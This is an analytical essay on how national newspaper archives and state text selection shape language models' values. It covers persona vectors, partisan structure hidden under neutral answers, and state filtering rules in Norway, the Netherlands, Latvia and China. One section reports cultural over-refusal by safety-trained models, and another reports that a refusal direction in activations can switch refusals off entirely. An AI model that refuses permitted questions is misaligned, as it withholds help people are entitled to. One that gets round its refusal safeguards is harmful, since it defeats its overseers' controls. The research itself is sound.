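Post-training could also reverse an effect. Adding stories of bad behaviour throughout pretraining made the base model somewhat worse, but the finished assistant was better than the one trained on unaltered text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the same kind of text came only at the end, the assistant stayed worse. Each model was trained only once, so chance may have contributed, but a shift in a base model does not guarantee a shift in the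 same direction in the assistant.

The late-training results in *Alignment Pretraining* also differ from those of Minder and colleagues, who found that first-person comments added only in the final stage hardly changed a model's priorities. This is possibly because the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described situations very like those in the test. Newspapers seldom match a survey question so closely, so the smaller effect found by Minder and colleagues may be the better guide for a library that adds its text late.

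### Why newspapers may work differently

Text about AI has an advantage over a nation's newspapers because it describes the character that the assistant is later told to play. A newspaper report on a strike describes dockers, employers and a minister without indicating which of them an AI should resemble. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents saying AI assistants care about animals made a model more compassionate than documents recommending animal welfare without mentioning AI did.

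The form of the text also matters. Minder and colleagues trained the smaller of their two model sizes on comments written in the third person, and it followed their written values hardly better than a model trained without comments. *Alignment Pretraining* tested fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories, about 880 million tokens in total, worked far less well than the targeted documents. The researchers think that too much of the text in stories goes to plot and scenery. Newspapers likewise devote most of their space to events, and much less to what people ought to do.

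Post-training also did little to address AI systems that deceive people or seek power, since its safety examples mainly concerned harmful requests from users. An archive's influence should similarly survive best on subjects that the example conversations rarely mention. A Norwegian model might keep a newspaper's views on wolves or compulsory Nynorsk lessons but lose the paper's views on women's work, which ordinary post-training is more likely to cover.

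### Persona vectors

If post-training selects a character, the base model must already contain it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such characters in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer calculates as a model processes text. They averaged the activations while a model wrote as someone with a certain trait, then subtracted the average while it wrote as someone with the opposite trait. The result is a persona vector:

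v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

Steering, which adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations while the model writes, tests whether v captures the trait. If it does, the trait should be stronger in the text.

Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what he would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They studied four traits: evil, flattery, rudeness and humour. In OLMo-3 7B, they could extract working vectors within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although humour barely appeared even by the end. In Apertus, a public Swiss model, vectors were present in the earliest saved copy available, at 1.4 percent of pretraining, so they may have formed sooner.

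The vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the fully post-trained OLMo. Fine-tuning on example conversations weakened only rudeness, and preference training then weakened evil and flattery. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training reshapes these traits without erasing them. The clearest exception is evil in Apertus, where vectors taken throughout most of pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant.

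These results support the selection view for broad traits found in any large collection of web text. They are weaker evidence about national values, because nobody has yet traced a vector for deference to authority or trust in unions. Also, because steering artificially pushes a model toward a trait, it shows that an assistant can still express the trait, but not that the trait affects its usual answers.

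The early formation of traits matters for national models that start from another developer's weights. Gemma's broad traits had probably formed long before it was trained on Norwegian newspapers, though the newspapers could still strengthen or weaken some of them. Researchers could test this for deference by extracting a vector for the trait from Gemma, then measuring how far activations shift along it in a model trained with the newspapers and in its matched control as both answer ordinary questions.

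### When post-training enlarges an effect

Post-training can strengthen the effects of earlier training as well as weaken them. Minder and colleagues trained one base model with value-laden comments from the start and another without comments. On dilemmas about AI, the model trained with comments chose the risky action 2.8 percentage points less often. After both had learned from the same 300,000 conversations, the gap was 18.2 points. The researchers used different prompts before and after post-training, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. In their smaller model, the gap after post-training was only 2.2 points.

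The comments gave the model a large advantage on the dilemmas when the same generator, working from the same written values, also wrote the answers in the conversations. When the researchers kept the questions but used ordinary answers, the comments no longer gave a large advantage. They call the successful combination persona binding because it attaches the character from pretraining to the assistant.

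The matching answers alone could have taught the values. To test this, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of their written values and repeated the fine-tuning. The model trained with comments still cited the missing article, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while the model trained without comments never cited it. Some of the behaviour must therefore have come from pretraining.

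The model trained with comments also kept its advantage on values after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, though both models got worse. This result may differ from that of the animal experiment because the comments were present from the start of pretraining, whereas the animal documents came late.

A library that does its own post-training could try something similar, for example by writing the assistant's answers in the style of its newspapers' editorials. The control model would need to be trained on exactly the same conversations. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the newspapers or the new conversations had changed the assistant.

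### Neutral answers from a partisan base

Even if two assistants give the same bland answers, the models underneath may still differ. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the assistant's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences and measured where each fell along that direction.

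The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster, and it called access to abortion a right. The assistant described the Medicare proposal neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The range of partisan scores shrank from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the assistant. One opening, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, widened the base model's range by scoring almost five standard deviations above the average, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07. Tam found the direction used for scoring in the assistant, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship itself.

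Tam then steered both versions towards specific kinds of political language, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. The base model's text changed accordingly, while the assistant's stayed balanced. But in her earlier work, steering the assistant along the whole partisan direction did make its text partisan. She concludes that post-training cut the link between the partisan structure and the model's usual output but left the structure in place. She examined only one model, and developers who want an assistant with a strong editorial voice may get a different result.

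This could easily make a test of an archive misleading. An assistant trained with newspapers and one trained without them might both say that opinions differ on the wealth tax, even though their base models lean in different directions. Those leanings might reappear when a user asks for an editorial. Forcing the assistants to agree or disagree would also produce a position, but Tam warns that the position may reflect the question format rather than an underlying lean.

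### Refusals on cultural questions

Post-trained models sometimes refuse to answer questions on sensitive subjects. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of these, compared with 12.4 percent of harmless questions.

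When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues used the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers at that moment to calculate an average implied answer. They measured the distance between this answer and the country's survey average as a fraction of the scale's length, then subtracted it from one to get an accuracy score. The implied answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely to sensitive questions. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, because safety training seems to block an answer that the model could have given.

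The difference is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The refused questions were also not the same as the answered ones, and the average difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. There is stronger evidence that something blocks answers. The researchers could move the refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing one direction in the model's activations. With refusals switched off, the model gave the answer its probabilities had implied.

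On 11 of the 29 sensitive questions, the results fitted a pattern in which models had a fairly accurate answer but refused to give it. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but wrongly. Changing the prompt might elicit the withheld answers, but correcting the wrong ones would require different training text, which a national archive might help supply.

Specialising in a language did not prevent refusals. Of the 26 models, ALLaM, which was built for Arabic, had the largest gap between sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 points. Its developers may have had their own reasons for avoiding these subjects, so the refusals need not come from Western safety rules. Asking in the local language lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average, and in Arabic the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on two thirds of the questions.

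Many of these prompts named a country, so the scores measure knowledge of that country's opinions more than the model's own values. Still, the same kind of block could hide much of what is distinctive about an old archive, because newspapers from 1900 differ most from modern text in their opinions on race and the punishment of children, and safety training is most likely to affect the model's answers on those subjects.

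### A test in three stages

Researchers with a matched pair of models should compare them as base models, as ordinary assistants after identical post-training, and as assistants whose prompts call on national or historical material.

For Borealis, which started from a post-trained Gemma, the nearest equivalent of a base model is the copy saved after training on Norwegian text and before the library's own fine-tuning. Researchers could keep the format constant by putting five neutral questions and answers before each test question as plain text, as Minder and colleagues did. Both base models and assistants can follow this pattern. Researchers should also test the assistants in their normal chat format, because that is what people use.

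For the third stage, researchers could ask the model for an editorial in a regional newspaper from 1975, the continuation of an article in period spelling, or advice from a Norwegian headteacher. The control model must get the same prompts, since it may also be able to imitate an old newspaper. Questions about what most Norwegians think test knowledge and should be kept separate. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, asking how an average citizen would respond brought answers closer to the national average but made the spread of answers less realistic.

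| Base models | Ordinary assistants | Assistants with national or historical prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ in the same way | Differ | The effect survived post-training |
| Differ | Alike | Differ | The archive's influence remains but is not part of the usual persona |
| Differ | Alike | Alike | Post-training removed the effect, or hid it from these prompts |
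| Differ slightly | Differ more | Differ | Post-training drew on what the archive had taught |
| Alike | Alike | Alike | The archive had no measurable effect on these values |

The third row is the hardest to interpret, because a prompt may be too weak to bring out a preference that is still there. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five ways of reversing models' preferences between political parties. Methods that left the weights unchanged succeeded in at most 20 percent of cases, while the strongest method that changed them succeeded in up to 77 percent. If prompts reveal no difference between the two assistants, researchers could compare the assistants' activations, or the probabilities the assistants assign to the permitted answers when they refuse to answer.

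They should then fine-tune both assistants on a few thousand unrelated examples and repeat the second and third stages. Companies that build on a national model will often do this kind of training themselves, and in the animal experiment 5,000 examples were enough to remove the difference.

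## Judging the state's part in choosing the text

If an archive's influence survives post-training, it reaches everyone who uses the assistant, so the public has an interest in how much of the text the government chose. A government can pay for an archive that collects everything under a fixed rule, license text from selected publishers, exclude sources it distrusts, or specify what the text may contain. Each of these gives officials more influence over viewpoint than the one before, and one programme may combine several.

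### From funding an archive to prescribing its content

Norway's legal deposit system is a good example of collecting by rule. According to the National Library of Norway's *Legal deposit*, the law covers all material published in the country in any format, including posters, websites and ephemera as well as books and newspapers. No official decides whether a pamphlet should be included. The budget still affects what a model can learn from. Brygfjeld reports that the library has digitised 95 percent of its books and 85 percent of its newspapers, but only 22 percent of its moving images.

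Estonia pays for a national corpus, which held 3.8 billion words by 2023. In early 2025 its government decided to open the corpus to technology companies, as Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik describe in *Small Languages, Big Models*. Meta was among the first to say it would use the text. This approach gives the state little influence over any finished model, because each company decides how much of the corpus to use and what to mix with it. Latvia and Lithuania keep more control over their language data.

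Licensing involves more choice. Norway's contract with Kopinor lets the library train models on newspapers but not on magazines, weeklies or the specialised press, which includes many union and trade magazines. The library holds the excluded publications under the deposit law. It alone decides which of the permitted publications each model learns from.

The Dutch project GPT-NL has funding from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, according to the news site IO+. It obtained the archives of more than 30 newspapers through their trade association, along with text from the news agency ANP. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the research institute TNO, one of the project's builders, said it expected this to double the amount of high-quality Dutch training text. TNO gave no political criterion there for choosing newspapers. Dealing with a whole association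 makes it harder for a government to favour friendly newspapers, but publications outside the association can easily be left out.

China's rules go furthest because they judge text by its content. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the registration of AI services with regulators. Under it, a developer must sample every source before and after collecting the text, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must also filter everything that remains, and at least 96 percent of a random sample of 4,000 or more items must then pass a manual check.

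The standard lists 29 risks that count as illegal or unhealthy. Many, such as ethnic hatred and violations of privacy, would appear in any country's rules. But the first group, headed "socialist core values", also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity.

Suppose an archive offers a developer 100,000 newspaper articles. If 4,000 of them break the rules, the developer can delete those and keep the rest, but if 6,000 do, the developer can't use any of the archive. Discrimination by sex, belief or region also breaks the rules, so newspapers from the 1920s could fail because of their prejudices, even if none of them criticised the Communist Party.

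In its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier draft as aimed mainly at content the Chinese Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the final version while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

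China also supplies approved text. A committee of the country's internet regulator released one such collection, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built a larger one, WanJuan, to match "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese as well as Chinese.

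Li Dong, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024) that a model's political stance depends mainly on its training corpus. The article calls for a national corpus that is open to the public and keeps to the correct political direction. Supporters of national models in Europe often assume the same causal link, though their aims are very different.

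### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

TildeOpen is an unusually well-documented case of excluding sources. The Latvian company Tilde trained this base model with EU funding on 2 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The model has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe two filters against Russian state propaganda and believe they were the first to use such an approach in training a language model.

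The first filter removed text in every language by web address. It covered Russian state outlets that the EU has sanctioned since March 2022, sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, and the Pravda network. Investigators found that this network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data rather than to attract readers. Bergmanis and colleagues call compliance with the bans a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But the EU ban may not apply to training, because they describe it as covering broadcasting and distribution, and training a model on a text is not obviously either.

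The second filter was Tilde's own choice and applied only to Russian. Tilde sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups, using a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. It then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. If these were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text that Tilde collected.

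Bergmanis and colleagues base their case on Russian law. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and another law effectively makes it a crime to publicly disagree with the state about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects therefore reflects what people are allowed to publish, which can be far from what they think. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that writers in the other languages can and do express opposing views.

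A filter against propaganda is also a political choice. Alex Colville, who studied Chinese AI at the China Media Project, argues in *_China_Chatbot_15* that Chinese developers have introduced official bias in the name of removing bias. DeepSeek reported filtering out "contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures", and Colville expects that its developers treated human rights as one of those regional values. Tilde differs in that it published its reasons and was responding to real censorship. But it also removed subjects on which its own country has a strong position, including history. Latvians and the Russian government disagree, for example, over whether the Soviet army liberated Latvia in 1944 or occupied it.

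Sorting by subject also removes text on both sides of an argument. The exiled news site Meduza publishes in Russian from Riga, and its reports on the war could easily be grouped with the Kremlin's reports. So could a forum post by a Russian-speaking Latvian about a grandparent's deportation. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, particularly from forums.

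Their claim about other languages is also doubtful. Serbian is one of the languages TildeOpen is meant to serve best. One of the model's sources is FineWeb-2, where Li and colleagues found many Serbian pages from government-controlled media, and Tilde did not filter Serbian by topic.

Keeping all the Russian text would have been a political choice too, and it would have favoured a government that imprisons its critics. Tilde could have addressed the same problem with a narrower filter, keeping exiled and independent outlets and deleting only documents that repeated the state's claims. Russian speakers could have checked a sample.

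Nobody knows how much difference the filter made. Bergmanis and colleagues did not run a matched comparison, because of the cost, and did not test for political bias, because most of the model's languages lack suitable tests. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, would take a tiny fraction of the 1.5 million GPU-hours that TildeOpen used.

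### Official memory and later governments

*The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) describes training datasets as selective reconstructions of the world that determine whose histories survive in detail. When a state chooses the text, its official account of the past could displace those of minorities and dissenters. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that governments usually intervene in language for their own ends, as when Moscow imposed Cyrillic script in the 1930s. Even support for minority languages can serve the central government. Spain's €1 billion plan for its languages includes Basque and Catalan, and Kayser-Bril suggests that this may partly be a way to outdo regional governments that want independence.

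Legal deposit is a good reply to this, since a library that must take everything cannot turn away a minority's newspaper. But deposit only helps people who managed to publish. For about a century, the Norwegian state pressed Sámi children to give up their language at school. The archive from those years presumably contains much more writing about the Sámi by Norwegian officials and journalists than writing by the Sámi themselves. The library could repeat its Sámi texts in the training data, as it did with Nynorsk newspapers, but that would not make up for texts that were never printed.

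Another reply is that someone always selects the text. Noh does not want governments to stay out, and argues that societies that don't govern their own data leave others to do it on terms those societies did not choose. The Dutch national library, KB, makes a similar case for public models, pointing out that nobody outside the commercial companies knows which Dutch text they used, and that much of it may be English or translated. Ceron and colleagues audited datasets that leaned left, which supports this reply because it shows that a corpus can lean without a government choosing it. But a ministry can adjust a corpus on purpose and for a whole country, so the bias of web text does not make state selection safe.

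China's government has used much the same argument. Pierson and Wang report that researchers in Beijing tested ChatGPT and complained in 2023 of its "biased commentary about China". ChatGPT had also called the basketball player Yao Ming a woman, so the researchers had reason to want better Chinese data. A government can use a complaint about foreign text to justify either a broad public archive or a censored one, so a programme's procedures are better evidence of the government's intentions than the reasons it gives.

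A later government would inherit even good procedures and could use them to choose different text. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes Waight and colleagues, who worry that states might start to exploit training data strategically. Colville told Pierson and Wang that China's data exports could give authoritarian states more power to dictate a chatbot's values. In Norway, a later government could change the selection under the existing contract, which leaves the choice of newspapers to the library. The library answers to the culture ministry, and new managers could drop some titles without asking Kopinor.

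A model's answers can also change quickly. Within about four months, an update made DeepSeek's R1 model less forthcoming about territorial disputes in the South China Sea and more emphatic in defending China's position, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). New post-training could have caused this without any change to the archive or web text used in pretraining.

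Publishing a model's weights gives users some protection against political change. Under the Norwegian contract, models the library has already shared remain available even if the agreement ends, so people could keep using an older version of Borealis.

They could also switch to another developer's model. Barmettler doubts that this gives them much political choice and calls it a "diversity illusion", because models from five countries took such similar positions on Swiss policy. A Swiss national model with a distinct outlook would add choice. But people often use a model that an institution chose for them. KB reports that the Dutch interior ministry is studying possible uses of GPT-NL. If the ministry adopts it, a citizen who writes to the ministry will not be able to choose which model helps draft the reply.

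### Hidden sources and missing publishers

Someone who distrusts a government newspaper can read it skeptically, but a chatbot's answer does not show which newspapers influenced it. Brandon Stewart, who worked on the Chinese media study with Waight, told Pierson and Wang that people would feel very differently about an answer if they knew it came from the *People's Daily*, with some trusting it more and others less.

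Supporters of open models reply that builders can publish the text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes one such release, with 36 billion tokens of Dutch in 21 collections, along with text in other languages and computer code. The release has already helped correct a public description of the project by Wolters Kluwer, which says GPT-NL avoids open-web crawls on principle. The published corpus includes selected text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The licensed newspapers are in a separate dataset that remains proprietary, as the paper explains, so outsiders cannot inspect them in the same way.

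Norway's newspaper corpus is also closed, because the contract does not let the National Library of Norway share it with third parties. Researchers could try to identify its contents by having Borealis complete distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with commercial models. But the library's licence terms prohibit users from intentionally recreating training material, so an auditor would probably need permission. Under the contract, the library can let Norwegian universities train research models on the text, and one of those universities could carry out an independent audit.

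Rights holders can also distort a corpus by withdrawing from it. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which pages to skip. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A corpus builder who respects these requests and licenses nothing may therefore end up with a larger share of unreliable text.

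Licensing can bring the reputable newspapers back, which is the best argument for the Dutch and Norwegian agreements. But licensing meant that GPT-NL gave up most of the training data it could lawfully have used, as Open Future points out. EU law allows developers to mine any text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.

Norwegian rights holders can still withdraw their publications from future training. They can also list single articles for removal because of privacy, defamation, copyright or any other reason they consider relevant. The library must delete the listed articles every three months. A newspaper could use this to remove a false accusation, but also an editorial it now finds embarrassing.

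The contract encourages publishers to stay by exempting those who do from one of the restrictions on using the models. It also makes a representative training set a condition of the agreement, so the library could renegotiate or leave if too many publishers withdrew. But "representative" here refers to volume, language, genre and period, not political outlook. If several conservative newspapers left and others of similar size and age remained, the library might have no grounds to object.

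### Checks a reviewer could demand

A parliamentary committee or national auditor could ask any of these programmes for five things. The table shows how far three of the programmes have gone towards providing them, according to their published documents.

| Check | Norway (Mímir and Borealis) | Netherlands (GPT-NL) | Latvia (TildeOpen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published selection rule | Partly: the contract sets limits, and the library chooses within them | Partly: clear for the public corpus | Partly: the paper describes its sources and filters |
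| A public list of exclusions | No: the contract gives access only to rights holders | No complete list known | Partly: the paper names the legal bans and four subjects |
| Matched models with and without the archive or excluded text | Trained for Mímir; none known for Borealis | None known | None |
| Tests of values before and after | None known | None known | None |
| Oversight by a body independent of ministers | No: the library and Kopinor oversee the contract | Partly: the national library has a say through a content board | None described |

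A selection rule should be precise enough for an outsider to apply it and get the same list of titles. An outsider could do this with "every daily newspaper in the deposit collection up to 2024, except those that opted out", but not with "publications that the library selects". The list of exclusions should give each title, the number of words removed and the reason. It could record that the library deleted a defamatory article without reprinting the article.

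Norway has come closest to releasing the models needed to test how the text affects a model's values. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the Mímir results could help to design a payment scheme for authors. The same kind of comparison, between models trained with and without the text, could also show its effect on values. The newspaper contract lets the library share the models it trains, so it could release both models.

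Of the rules and programmes discussed here, only China's standard calls for systematic political testing. It recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and requires at least 90 percent of a model's output to be free of the listed risks. It also includes questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot comply by making the model avoid politics altogether. These tests measure whether a model stays within limits set by the state. A before-and-after test would instead show how training on an archive changed a model's answers, so the public could judge whether the change was acceptable.

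The choice of questions matters in either case, which is one reason to want a body independent of ministers. KB has sat on GPT-NL's content board since 2024, but as a supplier of text. Suppliers are better placed to protect authors than to notice which groups are missing. In Norway, the contract's section on a "supervisory body" provides only for regular meetings between the library and Kopinor, and makes the library particularly responsible for checking that users follow the licence.

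Parliament could instead appoint a small panel for fixed terms, with members from the Sámi Parliament, universities and the press. The panel should be able to inspect the text, commission tests and publish the results before a model is released. It should not choose the text, because it would then be judging its own selection. It could start with the record of deleted articles that the contract already requires the library to keep, and publish the number of words removed from each newspaper.
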